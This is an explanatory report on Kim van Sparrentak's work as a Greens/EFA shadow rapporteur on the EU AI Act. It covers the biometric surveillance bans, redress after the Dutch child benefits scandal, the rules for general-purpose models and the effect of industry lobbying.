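# Kim van Sparrentak's fundamental-rights approach to the EU AI Act

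## Who is Kim van Sparrentak, and what was her part in the EU AI Act?

Kim van Sparrentak (born 1989) is a Dutch politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019 for GroenLinks, a green-left party. She was one of two members who negotiated the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, for Greens/EFA, the Parliament's group of green and regionalist parties. She negotiated for the group again when the EU amended the Act in 2026. She says she wants AI to serve society and respect fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment.

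She came to technology from environmental politics. According to EU Agenda's *From climate activist to internal market politician*, she studied political science and urban environmental management, worked for the Dutch environmental organisation Milieudefensie, co-chaired the Federation of Young European Greens and campaigned to close Belgium's nuclear power plants. In 2019 she was seventh on the GroenLinks list, which won three seats, and her 32,505 personal votes moved her ahead of higher-placed candidates. In 2024 she received 128,336 votes as the fourth candidate on the joint list of GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA), which won eight seats.

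Her main committee is Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). Greens/EFA's *Kim Van Sparrentak*, a profile from her first term, also lists her as the group's coordinator there, leading its work in the committee, and as a member of a special committee on AI. In that term she co-wrote EU laws that limited the influence of large technology companies and gave municipalities more say over which homes owners may let through platforms such as Airbnb. She has since worked on related issues. In February 2025, she declared in *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (Van Sparrentak, 2025) that she was following a file on AI and algorithmic management at work for the employment committee, where she is a substitute. According to CPDP's *Kim van Sparrentak*, a speaker profile from a privacy conference, she also wrote Parliament's report on addictive design.

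### How a bill becomes EU law, and what a shadow rapporteur can do

An EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the same text. In Parliament, a lead committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's amendments and speaks for it in the negotiations. *Top-down or bottom-up?* (Häge and Ringe, 2020) describes an auction in which political groups bid for this post with points they receive in proportion to their seats. The other groups may each appoint a shadow rapporteur. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, shadows coordinate their group's amendments and represent it in talks with the other institutions.

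Those talks, called the trilogue, take place behind closed doors. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, explains that the rapporteur leads Parliament's team, a committee chair or vice-chair presides over it, and the shadow rapporteurs are members. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Their deal then goes back to the committee for a single vote, and after that to the full Parliament and the Council. Members can still table amendments at that stage, but any amendment that passed would reopen the deal, so in practice they vote yes or no on the whole deal.

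A shadow rapporteur can therefore propose wording, trade support for it, take part in negotiations and advise her group how to vote, but she cannot write the report, lead the delegation or veto the result. Häge and Ringe nevertheless call shadows "highly consequential political actors". They cite a case in which a coalition of shadows sidelined an uncooperative rapporteur, and an earlier study of their own which found that members of small groups were well placed to broker between others. Their data come from the 2009–2014 Parliament, and being well placed to broker doesn't mean that a member does so. They also found that shadows mostly volunteer for their files, and that the group's coordinator decides when several members want the same one. If that still held in 2021, van Sparrentak very likely asked for the AI Act herself.

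IMCO shared the lead on the bill with the civil liberties committee (LIBE), so there were two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Greens/EFA split its own work in the same way. On the day of Parliament's final vote, Greens/EFA (2024) described van Sparrentak as its shadow in IMCO and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, as its shadow in LIBE. Their public statements roughly followed this split. In June 2023 she spoke about models like ChatGPT and energy use, while he spoke about the fundamental rights impact assessment and the bans. But Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Sergey Lagodinsky* describes the two as negotiating the Act together, so their statements are not a reliable guide to who negotiated which article. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* reported that in 2026 she kept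 her place in IMCO for the amendment, while the Czech member Markéta Gregorová took the one in LIBE.

Van Sparrentak's group, Greens/EFA, was too small to shape the AI Act through its votes alone. In February 2023 it was the fourth-largest group in Parliament, with 71 of 705 members, or a tenth of the house, according to EU Monitor's *Parliament's seven political groups*. After the 2024 election it fell to 53 of 720, or 7.4% (European Parliament, 2024). Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reported. Even if every Green voted in favour, well over 400 of those votes came from elsewhere. The position would have passed without the group, so whatever the group won, it won by persuading larger groups before the vote.

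Beyond its numbers, the group had the advantage that the chair of IMCO, Anna Cavazzini, was also a Green. But several groups claimed the same successes. Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) credited the group with safeguards on fundamental rights and the environment and celebrated a full ban on biometric mass surveillance. S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* counted the ban on live facial recognition among the social democrats' achievements. Both groups probably did push for a ban. The trilogue is even harder to reconstruct because, as Del Monte notes, the EU's court has remarked on the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. Outsiders know who gained or gave up what largely from the negotiators, including van Sparrentak.

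### What the Act regulates

Most of the Act's rules depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official outline of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character), emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping the internet for photographs to build face databases and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by police in public places. The 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, added the ninth prohibition, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

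The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. This level covers software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. Deployers, who use the system in their own work, have fewer duties, but some must assess how it may affect people's rights before using it.

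The next tier down has transparency duties. People should be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. Most other software, such as spam filters, has hardly any obligations under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not fit such a scheme, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The Act therefore places duties on the companies that provide these models, whatever their customers do with them, and stricter duties on providers of the most capable models. The Commission supervises these companies itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models.

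The main dates are these:

- April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 11 May 2023: IMCO and LIBE adopt a draft position. As Bird & Bird's *AI Act moves to plenary vote in European Parliament* noted, it added banned practices, high-risk categories and duties for providers of foundation models.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue opens the same evening.
- 8–9 December 2023: the negotiators reach a political deal. Two days later Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*, was already describing the discontent, with the details of the text still to come.
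- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text. The Council follows on 21 May.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force. Its first eight bans apply from February 2025.
- November 2025: the Commission proposes the AI Omnibus, which delays and changes some of the duties.
- 18 March 2026: IMCO and LIBE approve their report on the Omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The amendment enters into force in July.
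- 2 August 2026: the Commission begins enforcement and new transparency duties take effect, as Monterie (2026), in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, reported.
- December 2026: the ninth ban applies.

### What a fundamental-rights approach is

A fundamental-rights approach to AI law starts from what a government, employer or company could do to a person with an AI system. On this approach, the law should ban uses that no safeguard can make acceptable. For other uses, whoever wants to deploy the system should first work out whom it may harm and how. Since bans and assessments will sometimes fail, people also need redress: an explanation of the decision, somewhere to complain, and a court that can overturn it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, praised Parliament's 2023 position on similar grounds. In a statement carried by EUbusiness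 (2023), it welcomed the red lines, impact assessments and transparency requirements. Van Sparrentak argued for redress in March 2024, when she said that people would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as they had in the Dutch child benefits scandal.

The Commission built the Act on a different model, the product-safety law that the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer states what its product is for, identifies the hazards, reduces them to an acceptable level and checks the result against technical requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, and the product may go on sale in every member state. Inspectors can step in later. For most high-risk AI systems, the provider carries out the check without an outside body. Companies know the method, and it prevents 27 different national laws. Although she is a Green, Cavazzini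 named the single market as one of the two goals of EU digital rules, along with protecting citizens, when European Interest quoted her as committee chair.

The main difference between the two ways of thinking is how they treat harm that does not come from a defect. A face-recognition camera that keeps confusing one black man with another is a bad product, and its maker can improve it. A camera that recognises everybody correctly has no defect to fix, yet it allows the police to follow each passer-by through a city. Greens/EFA did not always separate the objection to errors from the objection to surveillance. In its June 2023 press release, the group explained its long campaign against facial recognition by citing discrimination and innocent people wrongly reported. Those concerns weaken as the technology improves, but the objection to surveillance itself still applies.

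Still, the contrast is one of emphasis. In its own outline, the Commission justifies the Act with the example of someone who cannot find out whether an AI system treated her unfairly when she applied for a job or a benefit. Its 2021 proposal already contained some bans. The negotiators argued about how much rights protection to build into a product law.

Other critics want rules to burden innovation as little as possible. They argue that compliance costs weigh most on small companies, that lawmakers cannot foresee what a young technology will be good for, and that Europe is already behind. This view gained ground after a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. According to Tech Policy Press' *One year on EU AI Act collides with new political reality*, the Commission's drive to "simplify" the Act followed that report.

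Van Sparrentak rejects the charge that the Act holds back innovation. In *Europarlementariër Kim van Sparrentak (GroenLinks)*, an interview with the Dutch IT magazine Computable soon after the December 2023 deal, she argued that most companies had little to fear because most of their software would fall outside the high-risk category. She disputed the consultancy KPMG's view that nearly all of it would fall inside. She said that good documentation was in a company's own interest, and that requiring some thought before a system went on the market could do no harm. The last round of talks had lasted 38 hours and needed the agreement of ninety people, and she argued that with so many parties any imbalance disappears by itself.

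Her point about scope is a fair reply to people who claimed the EU was regulating everything, but it doesn't address what the law costs a small company whose product counts as high-risk. Her point about balance is weaker, since ninety exhausted negotiators can also produce a clumsy text. She was not content with the balance herself. In the same interview, she said the Greens had wanted more rules, and she blamed industry lobbying for weakening the law.

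### "Surveillance states or tech capitalism"

In a Greens/EFA press release on 14 June 2023, the day Parliament adopted its position, van Sparrentak gave her best-known summary of what she wanted. She said AI should work for people, society and the planet, "and not for surveillance states or tech capitalism". Her opposition to surveillance states is classic rights thinking, which protects the citizen against the state. Her opposition to tech capitalism goes further. It fits the aims in her EU Agenda profile, which are to curb excessive market forces and break the power of Big Tech, and it helps explain why she put so much weight on rules for the companies behind the largest models. In the same statement, she complained of data centres "guzzling energy" and credited her group with the environmental provisions in Parliament's text. Not all of these concerns are fundamental rights in the legal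 sense. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats environmental protection as a principle for policy, and it does not include market power as such.

She also said that day that AI had enormous potential for "incredible developments and dangerous risks to humanity". In mid-2023 many people used words like these for the possibility that AI might escape human control or even cause human extinction. She does not seem to have explained what she meant by them. The rest of her statement deals with untested and biased models and with emissions. She came closest to an explanation six months later in the Computable interview, where the interviewer reports that the harm she wants the rules to prevent is harm by criminals, terrorists and states with bad intentions. Those are worries about what people may do with AI, and the interview does not connect them with her earlier phrase.

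## Which bans and legal protections did she seek, and which became law?

When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, van Sparrentak called for bans on the manipulation of citizens by social media platforms and on the surveillance of workers. Her part of Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* does not mention facial recognition. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, raised that issue and dismissed the Commission's conditions for police use as "a mere smokescreen". Van Sparrentak later signed and spoke for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but most of the group's published arguments for one came from Breyer and Lagodinsky.

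### The campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance

The same press release cited a YouGov poll from ten EU countries. Among respondents who took a position, 55% opposed facial recognition in public spaces, rising to 61% among those aged 18 to 34. Breyer spoke of the will of "the majority of our people", but the 55% excludes respondents without an opinion. Greens/EFA had commissioned the poll, according to *Protecting Privacy*, its early 2024 account of the campaign.

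By October 2021 van Sparrentak had signed an open letter, Patrick Breyer's *Vote today, to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe!* (2021), in which 25 members asked their colleagues to keep a call for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in a report on AI in criminal law. She signed as shadow rapporteur for the AI Act, alongside Benifei, its rapporteur. The signatories feared that dropping the call would set a precedent for the negotiations on the Act. Parliament backed a ban, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* reported, though its resolution had no legal force.

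The signatories argued that people who feel watched do not stand up for their rights. They also argued that the technology was not reliable enough, and that even a small error rate would produce mostly false alarms. In their letter, they mentioned false alarm rates of up to 99%. Such a figure can arise if, for example, 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is on a wanted list, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand. The police would then get about 100 false alerts and at most one correct one, so roughly 99% of the alerts would be false. The result depends on the error rate. At one false match in a million, there would be a false alert at the same station about once every ten days.

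They added that live recognition had never prevented a terrorist attack. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no EU country had explicitly allowed the practice and there was little European experience to judge it by.

At a cross-party event in November 2022, Birgit Sippel, a German social democrat, said that Parliament could not accept such systems even if they made no errors. Van Sparrentak also spoke, but Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* quotes five other members and only links to a recording of her speech. According to that account, the event ended with several commitments not to accept a trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The negotiators kept those commitments only if a ban with exceptions counts.

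By then Parliament was close to a majority for a ban. EDRi's *European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban* (2022) counted 24 members who had tabled amendments for a complete ban, covering both live and retrospective use, and said they represented 158. The larger number includes colleagues on whose behalf they acted, so it measures political backing rather than signatures. Tudorache, the liberal co-rapporteur, had earlier opposed a ban. In September 2022 his group, Renew, joined the Greens and social democrats in supporting one, as Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported.

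Parliament's position of June 2023 fully banned only live identification, though Greens/EFA celebrated it as a full ban. Pingen (2023) noted in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that police could still search recordings to prosecute serious crimes if a judge agreed.

### Why governments wanted exceptions

The Commission had already argued for exceptions in the recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, of its proposal. Parltrack's *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)* reproduces them with amendments by Rafaela, a Dutch liberal. The Commission described live identification as particularly intrusive and proposed to ban police from using it except to search for victims of crime, including missing children, to avert a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects of serious offences. It held that the public interest outweighs the risks in those situations. When a child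 has been abducted, for example, searching recordings days later may be too late. A court or independent authority would have to approve each use, with limits on time and place, and no government would have to allow the practice at all.

Hahn, who negotiated for the liberals in IMCO, answered that governments always claim good intentions. At the November 2022 event, she said that some member states were already working against democratic principles and that nobody should assume today's democracies will last. She was concerned about who might control the cameras in the future. She also said that only Germany opposed these tools in the Council.

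The Greens doubted that the exceptions would stay rare. According to Greens/EFA, courts used European Arrest Warrants to seek more than 6,000 people suspected of the relevant offences in 2021 alone, so a willing government could nearly always find somebody to search for. It would still need approval for each search, so the figure doesn't show how much surveillance will follow. Searching for one suspect also means scanning everyone else who walks past the camera.

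### What happened to the five practices

During the trilogue, Parliament's negotiators considered allowing limited live identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The outcome looks like such an exchange.

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
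| Live identification in public places | Ban for police, three exceptions; suspects only for offences carrying at least three years | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, three exceptions; at least four years and a shorter list of offences |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | High-risk, with extra limits on police searches |
| Emotion recognition | No ban; high-risk in policing | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
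| Biometric categorisation | No ban | Ban for sensitive traits, including gender and ethnicity | Ban on inferring some traits, such as race, religion and sexual orientation |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | Complete ban | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality |

The final Article 5 keeps the Commission's structure for live identification. Under the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a threat to life must be "specific, substantial and imminent", while a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable", which gives the police more discretion. In urgent cases, they may start before requesting authorisation, provided they request it within 24 hours, according to Pratesi and Straccia's *Prohibited AI Practices*. Parliament did obtain the higher sentence threshold, a fundamental rights impact assessment and registration of each system's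 use. The ban still covers only law enforcement, so facial recognition by a supermarket or a town council falls under data protection law instead.

In November 2024 van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Hahn, who had helped negotiate the text, were among 17 members who asked the Commission to clarify what counts as a publicly accessible space, in Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues' *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The matter came up again in July 2026, when Italy was considering a draft decree. According to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said that using AI to control where people go in public spaces was clearly forbidden. Government sources promised to respect the Act, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote. The spokesperson simplified the law, which lets Italy allow the three kinds of search if it passes suitable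 rules.

The Greens lost most on retrospective identification. EDRi had warned that authorities could use recordings to identify journalists or people seeking reproductive healthcare months after the event. The Greens first wanted a ban and then a restriction to serious crimes, but got neither. Hahn called the result an "attack on civil rights" and said that the drafters had changed the rule after the December 2023 deal so that police could search without court approval, as Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported. The adopted Article 26 partly addresses this criticism by requiring police to get approval from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a particular suspect. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect, and the offence doesn't have to be serious.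 Untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person remain illegal.

The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to what van Sparrentak herself had asked for in 2021, since it protects workers. It doesn't protect suspects or migrants, and police may still use purported lie-detection software, which the Greens had also wanted to ban. In a December 2025 speech, copied on the website of Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, she complained that call-centre workers get live feedback on their emotions and that bosses could track employees' Spotify use to learn how they feel. If the feedback comes from analysing workers' voices, the ban already applies and the problem is enforcement. Guessing a mood from a playlist uses no bodily data, so it falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition.

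Parliament's version of the ban on biometric categorisation included gender. The final version covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation, but not gender. Software that guesses from a face whether someone is a man or a woman therefore remains legal in many settings. The final ban also has an exception for the police.

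Parliament's committees voted for a complete ban on predictive policing, Computer Weekly reported. Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal whose amendments are listed on Parltrack, argued that such predictions contradict the presumption of innocence and reproduce past discrimination. The final text bans police from rating somebody as a future criminal based "solely" on a profile. They may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban mostly doesn't cover systems that predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

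### Does the law permit what it was meant to forbid?

Campaigners considered the Act's protections inadequate. Amnesty International's *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* said the three EU institutions had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance", and that no safeguard could prevent the harm. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) described the bans as "full of holes" and the Act as a step towards legalising live facial recognition. AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) added that the Act exempts systems used solely for national security, so a government could avoid every safeguard by invoking security. EDRi and Amnesty helped write the AlgorithmWatch analysis, so the three assessments are not independent.

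"Legalising" overstates the legal effect of Article 5, which does not itself authorise any police force to use live facial recognition. A national parliament has to pass a law first, and it may choose stricter rules or none of the exceptions. The Greens made this point in their account, noting that governments had been free to decide before the Act as well. But they also reported a fear that the conditions would serve as an "instruction manual". That political worry is reasonable, because a minister who wants live facial recognition can now say that Europe has considered it and written down how to do it properly.

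On the day of the final vote, Lagodinsky replied that protection against facial recognition "could have been more robust" but that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. Comparing the proposal with the final Act supports him on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing, where the Commission had proposed no bans and the Act has partial ones. It supports him much less on live identification, which the proposal already banned in part. His June 2023 claim that none of Parliament's bans had been in the proposal was therefore wrong on that point. EDRi was disappointed but saw some value in the result, because the EU had accepted the idea of banning uses of AI, which industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted.

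Neither side's case covers cameras used to detect behaviour rather than identify people. The Greens reported that France and Hamburg had begun using software to monitor public spaces for unusual behaviour. A ban on identifying people does little to restrict systems that work without identifying them.

### The child benefits scandal

Bans deal with practices that lawmakers can name in advance. Van Sparrentak's promise that people would never again "stand empty handed against a computer" concerned all other practices, and her example was a Dutch case. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare allowance. It could reclaim the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small error. Families lost homes and jobs. From 2013, the administration used a risk model to choose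 which applications staff should check, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator. Parents could not learn why the administration had picked them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Three months later van Sparrentak said that systems for ranking people in social security, loans and health insurance were prone to error and could have "disastrous consequences for people's lives". She did not name the scandal, but she was almost certainly thinking of it. She asked for certification of every high-risk system, human oversight, openness about the use of AI and a way to complain to the authorities. The Act's text includes most of these measures. The main exception is certification by an outside body.

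The scandal is a good argument for such protections but an imperfect test of them, because the computer did only part of the damage. It selected families for checks, but officials made the accusations, and a harsh reading of the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Parents could go to court, but for years this didn't help them, because the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019.

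### What a family could do now

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that scores the fraud risk of every household receiving childcare allowance. The software gives one family a high score. An official reviews their file, finds a gap in the paperwork, stops the payments and demands €15,000 back.

The Act treats software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Providers can exempt some systems that do preparatory work, which AlgorithmWatch criticised as self-regulation, and the agency might argue that this system only helps to choose files. That argument should fail, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission's recitals also excluded the administrative work of tax authorities from the high-risk category for law enforcement. The Dutch tax administration pays the allowance, but the family should still be covered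 because benefits have their own category.

Before first using the software, the agency must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Those areas closely match van Sparrentak's 2021 list. An ordinary employer who sifts job applications with AI has no such duty. The agency must record how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they risk, who will oversee it, and what the agency will do if things go wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

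A careful official might notice at this stage that foreign parents get higher scores, but AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the article contains no explicit duty to prevent a risk or to decide whether it is acceptable. Negotiators also removed a requirement to consult outsiders, such as the parents. The agency must publish a summary in an EU database, so a journalist could at least discover that the system exists. For police and migration authorities, that part of the database is closed to the public.

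After the official has made the decision, Article 86 gives the person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in it and of its main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system, and it must have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A demand for €15,000 is serious enough, but it is harder to establish that the decision rests on the software's output. The agency can argue that the score only prompted a review and that the missing paperwork decided the case. If a court accepts that, the family has no right to an explanation under this article, even though the agency reviewed them because of the score. The Dutch risk model worked this way, so the Act's effect is least certain in the case van Sparrentak chose to illustrate it.

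The family can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may do so. The wording includes organisations, though AlgorithmWatch objected that public-interest groups had no clear right to complain or to represent people. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it doesn't have to rule on the family's case and cannot cancel their debt. In 2021 van Sparrentak wanted a complaint procedure because she thought data protection authorities were too passive. Yet data protection law gives people more rights than Article 85 does. An authority must tell them the outcome of their complaint, and they can go to court if it does nothing.

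To get the money back, the family must use national law, first objecting to the decision and, if that fails, appealing to a court. The Netherlands is still reforming that part of the system. In the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the record of a debate on a later inquiry into fraud policy, a member complained that twelve months after the recommendations, the house was mostly being referred to other letters and bills.

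"Never again" was therefore too strong a claim, even before the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk duties. If the agency follows the Act, the family will know that software scored them and may obtain an explanation to put before a judge, neither of which the Dutch parents had. Dutch law, rather than the AI Act, governs whether the judge then cancels the debt.

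## What rules did she want for general-purpose AI models, and what does she say lobbying changed?

Van Sparrentak wanted binding rules for all companies that build large AI models, including compulsory testing and environmental standards. The Act requires testing only for the most capable models, and she says the law is weaker than she had hoped largely because of industry lobbying.

### How the models entered the bill

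The Commission's 2021 proposal barely covered general-purpose models. Just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the Council proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but it left the difficult details to the Commission. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that in Parliament in March 2023, Benifei and Tudorache suggested treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. It adds that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, objected that many of the activities this covered carried no risk.

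Parliament then chose a lighter regime. In May its committees added duties for foundation models, Euronews (2023) reported. The new Article 28b would have required every provider to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and to show the authorities how. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have had to disclose that the output was artificial and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In the plenary debate of 13 June, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), Hahn said members had deliberately chosen quality standards over bans or a high-risk label. Sarah Chander of EDRi thought the members had covered too little.

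Speaking after Hahn, Van Sparrentak asked whether elected representatives would set firm rules for AI or leave society's future to large technology companies under the pretext of innovation. She wanted legal limits for models like ChatGPT instead of self-regulation. She said Parliament's text would introduce the world's first reporting on the environmental impact of AI, and she wanted compulsory environmental standards for such systems too. She argued that Europe had to find its own way between China's surveillance and America's tech capitalism, so her slogan the next day referred to those two countries.

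She also remarked that whatever goes into an AI system comes out again, including discriminatory data. That is a good reason to regulate models as well as their uses. If a model has learned to associate certain surnames with fraud, every bank and benefits office that builds on it inherits the fault, and most of them can neither see the training data nor retrain the model. Hacker (2023), a German law professor, made the same point about cost in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, where he argued that it is better to fix an error at the source than a thousand times in deployment. Van Sparrentak's energy argument needed the standards as well as the reporting, since reporting alone saves no electricity.

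### What the companies wanted, and how often they met members

Van Sparrentak told Corporate Europe Observatory about her meetings with lobbyists in 2023. She said OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". In March, she said, members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments over mandatory ones. Other evidence fits her account. Minutes of a meeting that month show Microsoft asking the Commission to regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. Asking for flexibility is ordinary lobbying, and it can be reasonable when nobody yet knows which tests work.

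The same investigation counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society. The data came from Parltrack, which copied Parliament's register on 12 October, when it listed 12,924 meetings for that year. The investigators kept the meetings whose title or related file mentioned AI and sorted the lobbyists using public information. Their count therefore leaves out the last two months of the trilogue, meetings that members did not register, and any registered under a vaguer title.

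Meeting counts measure access, not influence. Van Sparrentak met OpenAI and Microsoft and still wanted binding rules. Companies also want different things. A bank that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model, for example, has good reason to want duties for the model's maker. The timing is ambiguous too. Meetings peaked at 67 in March, when the rapporteurs put forward their high-risk proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the lobbying explains why Parliament then retreated from the proposal, but Voss's objection may have been enough. Parliament first backed duties for foundation models in the June vote, after 225 of the 277 meetings had taken place.

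A post by Stanislas Polu, founder of the French startup Dust, comes closer to showing influence. After a dinner at the Élysée Palace, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state announce a policy based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the post in a later article on how European startups lobbied. Polu may have exaggerated his own importance, but he was describing influence on the French position, and France went on to lead the opposition to the rules for general-purpose AI models.

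### The dispute of November 2023

Spain, which chaired the Council, proposed stricter requirements for more powerful models (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*). France, Germany and Italy rejected this. On 18 November they circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). They called this "mandatory self-regulation" and argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself (Digital Watch, *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*).

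The companies behind this position included two young European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and of a productivity gap with the United States. Aleph Alpha asked governments to regulate only the applications.

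The three governments' argument about cost has some force, because a duty that costs every provider the same is a heavier burden for Mistral, which had 22 employees, than for Google. But Hacker cited an estimate by the Future Society, an AI governance think tank, that compliance would add roughly 1% to the cost of developing even fairly advanced models. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford that. It is also doubtful that the governments were defending European industry as a whole. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected Europeans mostly to build applications on American models. If he was right, duties on American developers would help more European companies than they burdened.

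Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting over the issue. Another ended on 27 November without progress, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported. The negotiators agreed on controls for generative AI on the first night of the December talks, while biometric surveillance was still unresolved, according to Fortune (2023). They kept duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models and others with a comparable impact. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, later credited Parliament's rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs with initiating these rules. Van Sparrentak was among them, but his remark doesn't show what she contributed personally.

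### What did lobbying change?

In her interview with Computable soon afterwards, van Sparrentak said the law had been considerably watered down and the big technology companies should be very content. However, the companies got only some of what they had asked for in the final Act, not all of it.

| Subject | What companies asked for in 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Microsoft: only the most capable; Google: no special tier for advanced models | Basic duties for all, stricter ones for the most capable |
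| Outside experts | Microsoft: no reference to independent experts | Providers evaluate their own models |
| Training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose copyrighted material | Copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Environment | Google and Meta: objections to impact reporting; Microsoft: a focus on energy efficiency | Energy use in the technical documentation, no binding standards |
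| Chatbots | Microsoft: transparency only for images, audio and video; Google: only for deepfakes | Chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI |

The companies got much of what they wanted on outside experts but little on training data and chatbots. Even where the Act matches a company's request, the request may not be the cause. For instance, negotiators were already discussing tiers when Microsoft asked on 13 October for a focus on the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside information, because the press reported the plan only four days later. If so, Microsoft was mostly responding to a plan the negotiators already had.

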